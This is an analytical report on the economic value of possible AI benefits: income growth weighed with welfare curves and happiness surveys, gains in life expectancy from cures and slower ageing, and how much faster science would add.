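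These figures are rough. They assume people's consumption is proportional to GDP, which also includes investment and some government spending. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* recommends measuring material living standards by actual individual consumption for this reason. Spending is also less unequal than income. People in the richest tenth spent about 18 times as much as people in the poorest half in 2025, according to Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*, while the income shares above imply a ratio of 33. Using the lower ratio, and leaving the middle group unchanged, reduces the gain from 2.0 to about 1.8. Accounting for inequality within each group would raise the gain, because the people furthest below their group's average have the most to gain.

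### Where the formula breaks down

The result for γ = 2 is absurd because it implies that the present life of the average person in the poorest half is worth far less than nothing. A year of life at the US standard is worth 6, but that person would gain 20 by reaching that standard.

The formula 7 − 1/c is negative when c is less than one seventh, or about $5,700 a year. The poorest half of the world averages about $1,900 on the figures above, which gives a value of −14. Taken literally, this implies that billions of people would be better off dead. Hardly anyone would accept that, least of all those people themselves, who work hard to stay alive. With γ = 3, the threshold rises to about $11,100, close to the average for the middle 40%. With γ = 1, it falls to about $100, so the problem practically disappears (own arithmetic).

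Even above these lines, the value of a year of life can come out too low. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life should be worth at least as much as a year's consumption, because people have to be alive to consume anything. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which falls below 1 when consumption is less than about $11,400 a year (own arithmetic).

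This happens because Jones fits the curve to one number, the value of a year of life in the United States today. Evidence supports the curve's height at current US consumption, but its height at a twentieth of that level comes entirely from the choice of γ. This matters little for his own argument, which is mainly about what happens as Americans get richer, but it makes a single curve with γ = 2 useless for valuing an end to poverty.

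One could instead use γ = 1 below the US level and γ = 2 above it. The two curves join smoothly because both have a value of 6 and a slope of 1 at that level. Raising everyone to the US level would then provide about two-thirds of all the welfare that extra income could ever bring the world's present population, and raising everyone to five times that level would provide 93%. If γ is 1 throughout, and we count gains only up to 55 times the US level, those shares fall to about a third and 60% (own arithmetic).

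The gain from catching up to the US level is 2.0 in both cases. The value of income above that level differs, so it matters whether the curve flattens there.

### What surveys of happiness show

Researchers have tested the curve's shape by asking people how satisfied or happy they are. If their answers track welfare and each doubling of income raises the answers by the same amount, γ is about 1.

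This pattern appears across countries. In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) looked for an income above which more money stops mattering, which other researchers had put between $8,000 and $25,000 a year. Their largest dataset, the Gallup World Poll, covered 155 countries and asked people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. They found no such threshold. The same proportional rise in GDP per person went with a larger rise in satisfaction among countries above $15,000 than among poorer ones. Taken at face value, that would mean a γ below 1.

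Other data were less clear. In the 2005–2009 wave of the World Values Survey, the slope for life satisfaction was slightly flatter among rich countries, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Stevenson and Wolfers also compared people within 98 countries, and found that the slope was steeper above a household income of $15,000 in 61 of them and flatter in 37.

Daily feelings are a harder test than life ratings, since people may rate their lives highly just because they know they are well off. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. But Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, used smartphones to ask employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and found that happiness rose as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

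Kahneman and Killingsworth, with Mellers, worked out the conflict between the 2010 survey and the smartphone data in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). The survey asked yes-or-no questions that most people with good incomes answered in the happiest way, so it could identify unhappy people but could not tell fairly happy people from very happy ones. In the smartphone data, happiness levelled off at $100,000 only among the unhappiest 15% to 20%, perhaps because money does little to relieve bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below.

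Even the levelling off among unhappy people may not be real. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at that income. When Arslan estimated the shape from the data, a flattening curve did not clearly fit better than a straight line. Any flattening seemed to begin above $200,000, where the sample had few people.

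These results fit γ = 1 much better than γ = 2. If γ = 1, about a third of the happiness gained between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 should come from the part above $100,000, compared with about a tenth if γ = 2 (own arithmetic). Killingsworth and colleagues found no significant change of slope at $100,000 for people in the middle of the happiness distribution, so the evidence favours a third.

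### The richest people anyone has surveyed

A fivefold rise in US consumption would take people close to the highest incomes that ordinary surveys cover. Stevenson and Wolfers used a 2007 Gallup poll because it had unusually high income categories. Only eight respondents had household incomes above $500,000. All of them said they were very happy, compared with 35% of those with incomes below $10,000.

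In *Money and Happiness*, Killingsworth (2024) compared 33,269 Americans with two wealthy groups from earlier studies: 2,129 millionaires from several countries and 49 members of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* reports that people on low incomes averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale of life satisfaction, while the wealthiest groups were close to 6. The gap in life satisfaction between the wealthy and people earning $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times the gap between those earners and people on low incomes.

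This is very hard to reconcile with a low ceiling. Suppose middle earners have five times the income of low earners. With γ = 2, the satisfaction gap between the wealthy and middle earners could never be more than a quarter of the gap between middle and low earners, however rich the wealthy were. With γ = 1, the upper gap could be three times the lower one, but only if the wealthy had 125 times the income of middle earners, or around $9 million a year (own arithmetic). Some people in these samples have incomes that high, though many of the millionaires probably do not.

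I would not put much weight on that comparison alone. Wealthy people who agree to answer a questionnaire may be unusually content, and they may differ from other people in health, age or freedom at work. Killingsworth warns that the study does not prove that money causes happiness. Happier people may also earn more because they are easier to work with.

Reading γ directly off a survey also requires assuming that the steps on its scale are equal. Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that they treat the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" as equal to the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", and nobody knows if that is right. A scale that stops at 10 also cannot record unlimited gains. The survey will understate the gains of the rich if people stretch the scale as their lives improve, and overstate them if the top steps represent smaller improvements than the lower ones.

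Economists who study risk tend to favour a higher γ. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts the measured value at around 1.5 but gives no source. Jones prefers values above 1 partly because lower ones would justify accepting almost any risk of extinction in exchange for infinite income, which he finds unappealing. I agree, but his objection concerns infinite income and has little bearing on a fivefold rise. Welfare could rise with every doubling of income up to several hundred thousand dollars a year and still level off at some higher income, and no survey could rule that out.

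### A steady gain can still be small

The surveys suggest that happiness keeps rising with income without levelling off early, but that it rises slowly. In the smartphone study, typical happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. At that rate, a fivefold rise in income would add about three points and a 55-fold rise about seven (own arithmetic). Killingsworth and colleagues note that in Kahneman and Deaton's earlier data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as a weekend and less than a third as much as a headache.

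Some studies find that income has no effect on daily feelings. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites one such result from the American Time Use Survey and a replication with German data.

Life satisfaction rises more with income than hour-to-hour feelings do, as the gap between 4 and 6 on Killingsworth's 7-point scale shows. People who care mainly about those feelings should therefore expect less from AI's extra income than people who care about their satisfaction with life as a whole. Jones's formula is based on what people will pay to avoid dying, which could reflect either concern or something else, such as wanting to see their children grow up.

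Part of the benefit of a higher income may also come from having more than other people, which growth that makes everyone richer cannot provide. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, tested this with 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. Higher absolute income and higher income relative to others in the area both reduced negative emotion, but only higher relative income improved positive emotion. On this evidence, general growth would reduce negative emotion without increasing positive emotion.

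Comparisons between countries give some reassurance that people care about more than their rank among their compatriots. If they cared only about rank, the average Dane would be no more satisfied than the average Kenyan. Stevenson and Wolfers found a correlation of 0.79 between a country's GDP per person and its average ladder score, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of this must reflect other advantages of rich countries, such as better health and government. But if AI raised poor countries to rich-country incomes, it might bring some of those advantages too.

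### Would the extra income reach the poor?

Most of the value of catching up goes to the poorest half of the world, who gain 3.1 each when γ = 1. Whether AI produces this value depends on who receives the extra income, which the growth forecasts for the United States do not show.

The value of extra income depends heavily on who receives it. Raising US incomes by 25% would take about $7.5 trillion a year, while raising the incomes of the poorest half of the world by 25% would take about $4.2 trillion. If γ = 1, each person's welfare rises by the same amount in both cases. The second group has 12 times as many people, so a little over half the money would do 12 times as much good (own arithmetic).

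The World Inequality Lab estimates that income per adult has grown by 1.8% a year in the poorest half since 1980, compared with 1.2% in the richest tenth. Brookings expects inequality in spending to keep falling until 2035. But the poorest half have such low incomes that faster percentage growth still brings them much less money. On the figures used here, 1.8% adds about $75 a year to their average income, while 1.2% adds about $1,650 in the richest tenth. The poorest half would take about 170 years to reach today's US level at 1.8% a year, 63 years at 5%, and 32 years at 10% (own arithmetic).

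AI could help people in poor countries escape poverty faster. A poor country can use software that someone else paid to develop, and many chatbots are already free. A clinic without a doctor or a school without enough teachers may also gain more from a competent AI than a well-staffed one would. But AI could equally close off the usual route out of poverty. Many countries have grown by selling goods and services made with cheap labour, and their workers would lose that advantage if machines became cheaper still. The profits would then go to the machines' owners, most of whom would probably live in rich countries.

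Global Finance's *The Poorest Countries in the World* puts purchasing power in the ten poorest economies at about $1,700 per person, roughly a fiftieth of US GDP per person. If γ = 1, reaching the US level would be worth about 3.9 to someone there, almost as much as a 55-fold rise in income would be worth to an average American (own arithmetic).

Everyone could have a US income without the world economy becoming unrecognisably large. If all the growth went to people below that level until they reached it, total output would have to rise to about 3.6 times today's, which would take 52 years at 2.5% a year. If everyone's income grew at the same rate instead, output would have to rise about 21-fold before the average person in the poorest half reached a US income (own arithmetic). By then the average American would be consuming about $850,000 a year, far more than any whole society has experienced.

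## How much of the value of better health depends on living far longer than people do now?

If γ = 2, unlimited income would be worth about as much to an average American as 6.7 more years of life. Medicine could plausibly add more years than that, so for people in rich countries, better health may well be worth more than higher income. But the longest lives forecasters imagine are far outside familiar conditions. The share of the health gain that falls within familiar conditions can range from about 1% to over a quarter, depending mainly on how much weight people give to years centuries away.

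Health could improve in four steps. First, life expectancy everywhere could rise to the level of the longest-lived countries. Doctors could then cure the major diseases, then slow ageing enough to add about ten years to the average life, and finally hold everyone's risk of death at that of a 20-year-old.

### How many years each step would add

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years. According to The Star's *Women top last year's global life expectancy rankings* (2026), it is highest for women in Japan, at 87.33 years, and for men in Sweden, at 82.52. These average about 85, so raising the global figure to that level would add about 12 years.

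Demographers use life tables to estimate how much a cure would add to life expectancy. An ordinary life table shows how long people would live on average if they faced one year's death rates throughout their lives. A cause-eliminated table is calculated with the death rate from one disease set to zero and the others unchanged, so people who would have died of that disease live until something else kills them. The next table gives results for 2025 from *死因分析*, an analysis of causes of death by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare.

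| Cause removed | Men who would die of it | Years added, men | Women who would die of it | Years added, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 25.4% | 3.07 | 19.0% | 2.66 |
| Heart disease | 13.6% | 1.36 | 14.4% | 1.08 |
| Stroke | 6.0% | 0.64 | 6.3% | 0.55 |
| All three | 45.0% | 5.84 | 39.7% | 4.77 |

Nearly half of Japanese men would die of one of these three diseases, yet curing them all would add less than six years to the average man's life. Most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else. A cure for cancer would give each man who would have died of it about 12 more years, or 3 years averaged across all men (own arithmetic).

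The gains are so small because the risk of death rises quickly with age. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, fit a curve to US mortality in which the death rate rises by about 10% with each year of age, and so doubles about every seven years. Halving the death rate at every age would therefore give people the risk they had seven years earlier and add roughly seven years of life. More generally, removing a share s of deaths at every age adds about ln(1/(1−s))/0.0966 years. Eliminating cancer, which would otherwise kill 25.4% of Japanese men, adds 3.0 years by this formula, very close to the ministry's figure. Even a 90% cut in deaths at every age would add only about 24 years (own arithmetic).

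Cures add far more years of life when a disease kills the young. *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa* estimates that eliminating HIV and tuberculosis there in 2004–2007 would have raised life expectancy by 10 years for 15-year-old boys and 14.7 years for girls of the same age. By 2017–2018 the gain had dropped to about 3 years for both, because far fewer people were dying of the two diseases.

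Gains also vary between countries with older populations. *Potential gains in life expectancy by eliminating deaths from cardiovascular diseases* finds that removing chronic ischaemic heart disease alone would have added 3.55 years to life expectancy in Slovakia in 2012–2014. Slovakia would get some of that gain by catching up with Japan, where fewer people die of heart disease, so the Japanese figures are a better guide to what cures would add after that. Prevention has similar limits. *The Impact of 51 Risk Factors on Life Expectancy in Canada* finds that eliminating every risk factor it covers, including smoking and high blood pressure, would add 6.26 years for men and 5.05 for women.

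*The adult mortality profile by cause of death* warns that these tables are thought experiments. They assume that people saved from one disease face the same risks from other diseases as everyone else. But someone saved from a heart attack may also be more likely to have a stroke, and a cure for heart disease alone would then lengthen life by less than the table suggests.

Slowing ageing lowers the risk of many diseases at once. On the US mortality curve, ten extra years of life would require death rates to fall by about 62% at every age (own arithmetic). Holding mortality at a 20-year-old's level would go much further, because the risk of death would stop rising with age. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives death rates for all Americans of that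 age, which imply about 1,200 years, or 840 for men and 2,260 for women (own arithmetic). Young men die much more often than young women, and most deaths at that age have external causes such as accidents.

| Step | Life expectancy reached | Years added |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone catches up with the best countries | 85 | 12 |
| Cures for cancer, heart disease and stroke | 90 | 5 |
| Slower ageing | 100 | 10 |
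| A 20-year-old's mortality for life | 1,400 | 1,300 |

### What the gains are worth in money

Economists convert these gains into money using the value of a statistical life (VSL). *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) starts from a VSL of $6.3 million, a figure the US Environmental Protection Agency has used. The paper spreads this value over a person's remaining years and counts leisure as well as income, so retired people's years have value too. It estimates that a year of life is worth the most at about age 50, at over $350,000, and less than half that by age 80.

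A medical advance raises a person's chance of being alive at each later age. Murphy and Topel multiply each increase by the value of a year at that age, discount the results and add them up for all Americans, living and not yet born. By this method, a permanent 1% cut in cancer deaths is worth nearly $500 billion, and a cure about $50 trillion. A 10% cut in deaths from all causes is worth $18.5 trillion, of which $5.7 trillion comes from fewer deaths from heart disease, stroke and other cardiovascular diseases.

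Scott and colleagues apply a similar method to ageing itself, using a value of a statistical life of $11.5 million. They estimate that slowing ageing enough to add one year to US life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. At 2% interest, the larger sum equals $7.2 trillion a year, or about a third of US GDP in 2019. Economists forecast that very capable AI might add about 25% to US output by 2050, and extra income is worth less to people as they get richer. Ten more years of life could therefore easily be worth more to Americans than the extra growth.

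The exact sums are less reliable than that comparison, because they rise and fall with the VSL and depend on other choices too. An earlier study estimated that a slowdown in ageing that added 2.2 years would be worth $7.1 trillion to Americans over 51. When Scott and colleagues adjusted their model to match that study's VSL, discount rate and age range, they still got $21 trillion. They attribute the remaining gap partly to the earlier study's assumption that the improvement would arrive gradually.

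The totals also leave out the cost of treatment. Murphy and Topel estimate that the increase in Americans' life expectancy between 1970 and 2000 was worth $95 trillion, while the added medical spending came to $35 trillion. For women over 65, the added spending exceeded the value of the extra years, though this comparison ignores improvements in their quality of life. A cure that AI discovers could also be worth much less than its health benefits alone suggest if it requires years of expensive care.

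Both studies cover only the United States, so they leave out most of the value of catching up. Monetary estimates would also understate that value, because people in poor countries can pay less for an extra year of life, however much they want it.

### Why one cure raises the value of the next

Suppose two diseases each kill half the people who reach 70, and anyone who survives both lives ten more years. Without a cure, a quarter survive, so people live an average of 2.5 years past 70. Curing one disease raises that average to 5 years, and curing both raises it to 10. The second cure therefore adds twice as much as the first, whichever disease is cured first (own arithmetic).

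The Japanese tables show a weaker version of this effect. Removing cancer, heart disease and stroke together adds 5.84 years for men, while the gains from removing each one separately add up to 5.07. Murphy and Topel find that the fall in US death rates between 1970 and 2000 made further medical progress 18% more valuable, partly because more people were living long enough to benefit from it.

Scott and colleagues estimate that slowing ageing in 2050 enough to add another ten years of life would be worth $370 trillion, slightly more than the first ten years. Each person would value the second ten years less than the first, but more old people would benefit. The gains from an AI that cured diseases one by one would therefore look disappointing at first and then grow.

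### Healthy years and frail years

Scott and colleagues compare four ways of improving old age, which they name after fictional characters. The Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels* never die but keep getting frailer. Dorian Gray stays healthy until he dies at the usual time, Peter Pan never grows old, and Wolverine, a Marvel character, heals damage that ageing has already done. The table shows what the first extra year is worth to a 40-year-old American in each case except Wolverine.

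| Improvement | Value of the first extra year |
|---|---|
| Longer life with no improvement in health | $199,000–232,000 |
| Better health with no change in lifespan | $430,000–473,000 |
| Slower ageing, which improves both | $334,000 |

The table suggests that a year of life is worth considerably more when better health comes with it. It does not show that people would prefer better health alone to slower ageing, because the figure for better health alone is for an extra year of good health, while the figure for slower ageing is for an extra year of life. Good health also helps further years keep their value. The thirtieth extra year is worth 63% less than the first if people only live longer, but 43% less if they also age more slowly (own arithmetic, using the lower figure for longer life).

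This result comes partly from the model's assumptions. The model multiplies the pleasure people get from consumption and leisure by a measure of health, so frail years are bound to count for less. Murphy and Topel's model also multiplies by health, and they infer the decline in health from a decline in spending as people age, but spending could fall for other reasons. They also quote an official review that found no published evidence that people with chronic illnesses would pay less than others to live longer. Frail people may therefore value their remaining years more than a healthy 40-year-old expects.

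The distinction between longer life and better health still matters for AI because curing a deadly disease does not necessarily prevent frailty. If people escaped cancer only to spend the extra years with dementia, most would probably want considerably fewer of those years than life tables project. Murphy and Topel roughly estimate that improvements in quality of life after 1970 were worth about twice as much as the gains in length of life.

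### Dividing the gain between familiar and radical

In Bostrom's figures, having a 20-year-old's mortality rate would raise a person's remaining years of life from 40 to 1,400. If every year counts equally, the first 20 extra years, which bring the total to 60, make up 1.5% of that 1,360-year gain.

People may value an extra year less the more years they already have. Bostrom models this with a curvature of 0.26, which he calls typical of health economics. A life of x years is then worth x^0.74/0.74, and the first 20 extra years make up 2.7% of the gain (own arithmetic).

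A higher curvature would not change the result much. Bostrom remarks that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. With a curvature of 0.26, someone would take this gamble if the chance of doubling were above 60%. Even for a more cautious person, who would need a 90% chance, only about 9% of the gain comes from the first 20 years (own arithmetic).

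Discounting has a much larger effect. If the yearly risk of death is constant at m and the discount rate is ρ, a life is worth 1/(ρ + m) years at present value. With a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18.2 years, one of 60 is worth 21.4, and one of 1,400 is worth 32.6. The first 20 extra years make up about 23% of the gain from raising life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 (own arithmetic). Even an endless life would be worth only 33.3 years, and people with a life expectancy of 40 years already have more than half of that.

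The earlier calculation used the same discount rate but assumed that everyone lived for exactly the expected time, and it gave a share of about 45%. The share is lower with a constant risk of death because many people would then die within the next few decades. Lowering their risk to a 20-year-old's would save most of them, so more of the benefit would come soon. In reality the risk rises with age, so the true share probably lies between 23% and 45%.

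Scott and colleagues' figures give a similar answer by a different method. Their 40-year-old has 39.5 years left, close to Bostrom's 40, and each further year of slower ageing is worth a little less than the one before. If the value kept falling as fast as it does between the twentieth and thirtieth extra years, the first 20 would provide about 35% of the value of living indefinitely (own arithmetic). The 35% is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates far beyond the 30 extra years the model covers, and slightly more than half of the total value comes from the years after those 30.

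Bostrom suggests that a gain of only 20 years might reflect a failure to address ageing. Without ageing therapies, catching up and curing the three diseases would add about 17 years, slightly less than his figure. The next table shows how the familiar share changes when ageing therapies count as familiar (own arithmetic).

| What counts as familiar | Extra years | Share if every year counts equally | Share with a curvature of 0.26 | Share at a 3% discount rate |
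|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up and cures only | 17 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 20% |
| Ten years from slower ageing as well | 27 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 28% |
| All ageing therapies | 1,360 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These shares assume that people alive today would gain as many years as newborns. That is too optimistic for the smaller gains, because part of the benefit of catching up comes from preventing childhood deaths.

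Adding ten years of life through slower ageing is a borderline gain, and counting it as familiar changes the shares only modestly. Counting all ageing therapies as familiar changes them greatly. That choice is hard to square with the sorting rule, which applies to the whole life, because a society of people who expect to live 1,400 years would have to change in ways that go well beyond medicine. This is so even if a healthy 20-year-old body is familiar and each year of a very long life might feel ordinary, as someone defending the choice could argue.

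### What would happen to pensions, careers and families?

If poorer countries caught up with rich ones in life expectancy, they would face problems that rich countries already have. At 2025 death rates, 50.8% of Japanese women and 26.7% of Japanese men would reach 90, according to *寿命中位数等生命表上の生存状況* from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Poorer countries would have to pay for much longer retirements, but they could copy arrangements that exist elsewhere.

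Cures would lengthen retirement somewhat. A 65-year-old American can expect to live 19.7 more years, and judging by the Japanese tables, curing the three diseases would add about 4. Someone who started work at 20 would then have to retire at about 68 instead of 65 to spend the same share of adult life working. If slower ageing added another ten years, the retirement age would have to rise to about 75 (own arithmetic). People could probably work that long if they aged more slowly, but not if they lived longer without ageing more slowly.

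Families would change gradually too. If people lived to 100 on average and had children at 30, those children would typically be about 70 when they inherited. Many families would have four generations of adults. Inheriting later would be awkward for people who count on the money to buy a home, but these changes would leave most institutions recognisable.

A life expectancy of 1,400 would change society radically. Anyone who retired at 65 would spend 95% of their life retired, so people would have to work for centuries, live on investments, or rely on machines to support them. A marriage for life could last a thousand years. Judges and professors could keep their jobs, and landlords their property, for just as long, and younger people might never get either unless governments limited how long anyone could hold them.

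Children would also become rare unless the population grew without limit. With 8 billion people and a life expectancy of 1,400, about 5.7 million people would die each year, compared with about 62 million now. If births only matched those deaths, people under 18 would make up about 1.3% of the population (own arithmetic).

### Could medicine stop ageing?

The best evidence that medicine can slow ageing comes from animals. Some drugs extend the lives of mice, and *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* discusses how researchers could look for similar effects in people. For example, they could give healthy middle-aged adults metformin (a diabetes drug) or one of two other candidates for a year, check whether the adults' blood chemistry changed as it does in longer-lived mice, and then run longer trials of any drug that passed. Choosing drugs for these trials is still far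 from showing that they lengthen human lives.

Scott and colleagues use a study of 41,204 men with diabetes, whose average age was 75, to estimate what metformin might do. If the drug's apparent effects on disease are real and apply to everyone, starting treatment at 75 would add about 2.9 years to life expectancy at birth. But they stress that large trials have yet to confirm those effects, and that the drug may do much less for women, younger people and people without diabetes.

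Reversing ageing would be more ambitious. Scott and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers restored vision by returning cells to a more youthful state, and others in which people's biological age fell, as measured by chemical marks on their DNA. These experiments suggest that some of the damage from ageing is reversible, but none showed that treated people live longer.

For Americans in their early eighties to have the same death rate as those in their early twenties, a therapy would have to cut their death rate by almost 99%, from about 6% a year to 0.08%. Among people in their late nineties, the rate is more than 350 times that of people in their early twenties (own arithmetic). At current death rates, 2% of Americans would reach 100, and they would live another 2.2 years on average. Curing the three major diseases would remove less than half of all deaths, and nobody has shown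 that any treatment can stop the risk of death from rising with age.

A 1,400-year life may still be possible. Young people can go decades with very little risk of dying from disease, and an AI far better at biology than people are might find ways to keep the body in that state. But this would require discoveries nobody has made, whereas whole countries have already achieved the gains from catching up.

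Delaying ageing by about ten years seems much more plausible, since death rates at older ages have already fallen. Murphy and Topel note that a 55-year-old American man in 2000 had the same risk of dying as a 49-year-old in 1970. Much of this six-year gain came from progress against heart disease. At the same pace, a ten-year gain would take about 50 years (own arithmetic).

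## How much would faster science add?

At the pace of the late twentieth century, medicine would take about 50 years to delay ageing by ten years. AI might shorten that time, but adding faster science to the gains from growth and health would count the same benefits twice, although forecasters often list it separately. People value a cancer drug because patients live longer, and a better battery because it makes electric cars cheaper, and these benefits are already counted under health and growth.

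Faster science mainly changes when gains in income and health arrive, and whether some of them arrive at all. But some people also value knowledge for its own sake. They want to know how the universe began even if the answer never leads to a product, and governments build telescopes partly for that reason. This knowledge is worth something, but it is hard to price and probably worth little next to a cure for cancer.

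### From a discovery to a benefit

A new drug starts as an idea about what goes wrong in the body. Researchers test it on cells, then on animals and then on people. If regulators approve it, factories have to make it, doctors prescribe it and patients take it. AI can clearly speed up the thinking, but its effect on the other steps is less obvious. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and a trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years.

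AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives typical figures for drug trials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 trials, which test safety, take several months. Phase 2 takes up to two years and phase 3 takes one to four. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass phase 3, so only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases (own arithmetic). If AI chose candidates well enough to double the pass rate in phase 2, twice as many drugs would succeed, even if no trial ran faster.

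Other research has similar delays. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, assume that benefits take three years to arrive for product development by companies, six years for applied research and 20 for basic research. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Jones who wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*.) Weighted by US spending on each kind, the average is 6.5 years. Construction can add to the delay, because a reactor design produces no electricity until someone builds the reactor.

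### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei forecasts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of such progress comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or genome sequencing, and that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few scientists tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

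He also lists five things that more intelligence cannot simply overcome:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
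- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that work. His examples include nuclear power and even elevators.
- **The laws of physics.**

Because of these limits, he expects a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. Each project involves some unavoidable delay, but an AI could run many projects at once.

He argues, more convincingly than one might expect, that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need huge studies to detect such a small effect. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that worked five times as well would need about a twenty-fifth as many (own arithmetic, from the standard formula for comparing two averages). Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

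This works less well for ageing, where the effect takes decades to appear. Amodei concedes that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know it by then. Researchers would need a quick way to measure whether a person is ageing more slowly, and it would have to stay reliable once they started using it to choose drugs.

The tenfold figure also depends on the rest of biology speeding up as much. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its present speed. Progress would then be 5.5 times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of it would take 9 to 18 years (this report's calculation). Amodei assumes that the other half mostly follows from the major discoveries. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress,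 because human imperfections and legal constraints seem more binding than Amodei allows.

### The case for ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research and development (R&D) will not be AI's main contribution in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They start with US output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. In official statistics, R&D by private firms accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that publicly funded research added roughly as much again. Research therefore explains only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from capital deepening (more machines and buildings per worker), and much of the rest came from better management, experience and the spread of existing methods.

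Some analysts conclude that AI would add more by doing ordinary jobs than by automating research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. These analysts accept that an AI that automated all research and did nothing else would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

They also doubt that research will be automated early. They looked at 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six, such as writing grant applications. The other eight include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. An AI that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs too.

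The weak-links formula gives a rough idea of what this means for Amodei's forecast. If AI did those six tasks at no cost and the scientists moved to the other eight, medical research would produce 2.2 times as much with σ = 0.3, or 3.1 times as much with σ = 0.5. For a tenfold increase, machines would have to do 80% of the tasks with the lower σ, or 68% with the higher one (own arithmetic, treating the tasks as equally large). That would probably take capable laboratory robots or, as Amodei imagines, an AI directing people's experiments, which would require hiring far more laboratory staff.

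### Is research really only a fifth?

The one-fifth figure counts research separately from capital deepening, but in standard growth theory, companies keep adding machines per worker only because technology keeps improving. Without new technology, each extra machine would add less output until companies stopped adding them. If capital receives a third of income, research's direct contribution of 0.4 points supports about 0.6 points of growth in the long run. That raises research's share from a fifth to nearly a third (own arithmetic).

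The definition of R&D is also narrow. A manager who finds a better way to run a warehouse has discovered something, but it doesn't count as R&D in the statistics. Jones and Summers cite a European survey in which formal R&D made up 55% of what firms spent on innovation. This reply supports the case for discovery in general more than the case for Amodei's datacenter of scientists, since an AI would presumably have to work in warehouses to improve them.

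The benefits of research also spread far beyond whoever pays for it. To capture all of these spillovers, Jones and Summers compare the whole country's spending on research with the whole country's growth:

benefit per dollar = β × (g/r) / (x/y)

Here g is the annual growth of income per person, r is the discount rate and x/y is the share of GDP spent on research. A year of research raises income by g permanently, which is worth g/r today. With g = 1.8%, r = 5% and x/y = 2.7%, each dollar returns $13.30. The factor β, initially 1, corrects for whatever this calculation leaves out. An average delay of 6.5 years lowers β to 0.72 and the return to $9.60. If new ideas are useless without new machines, and the cost of all capital deepening is included, the return falls to $4.

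In the basic formula, all growth comes from research, an assumption Erdil and Barnett would reject. But even if research produced only a fifth of growth, a dollar spent on it would still return about $2.70, or $1.90 after accounting for the delay (own arithmetic). Both sides can therefore be largely right. Countries spend so little on research that it can be an excellent investment and still produce a small part of total growth.

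These are average returns, and a huge increase in research might bring less per dollar. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* estimates that the best level of US R&D spending would be more than four times the actual level. But millions of AI scientists would presumably be much more than a fourfold increase, and we can't tell from past data how much the last million would add.

The benefit also depends on the discount rate. At the 5% rate Jones and Summers use for delays, a 20-year wait removes 63% of the benefit. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving uses 0.2% in a similar calculation and finds that a 50-year wait would remove about 10%.

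If most of the benefit of faster science spills over to other people, AI companies can earn more by selling office assistants than by curing rare diseases, as Erdil and Barnett point out. Faster science may then depend on governments and charities paying for it.

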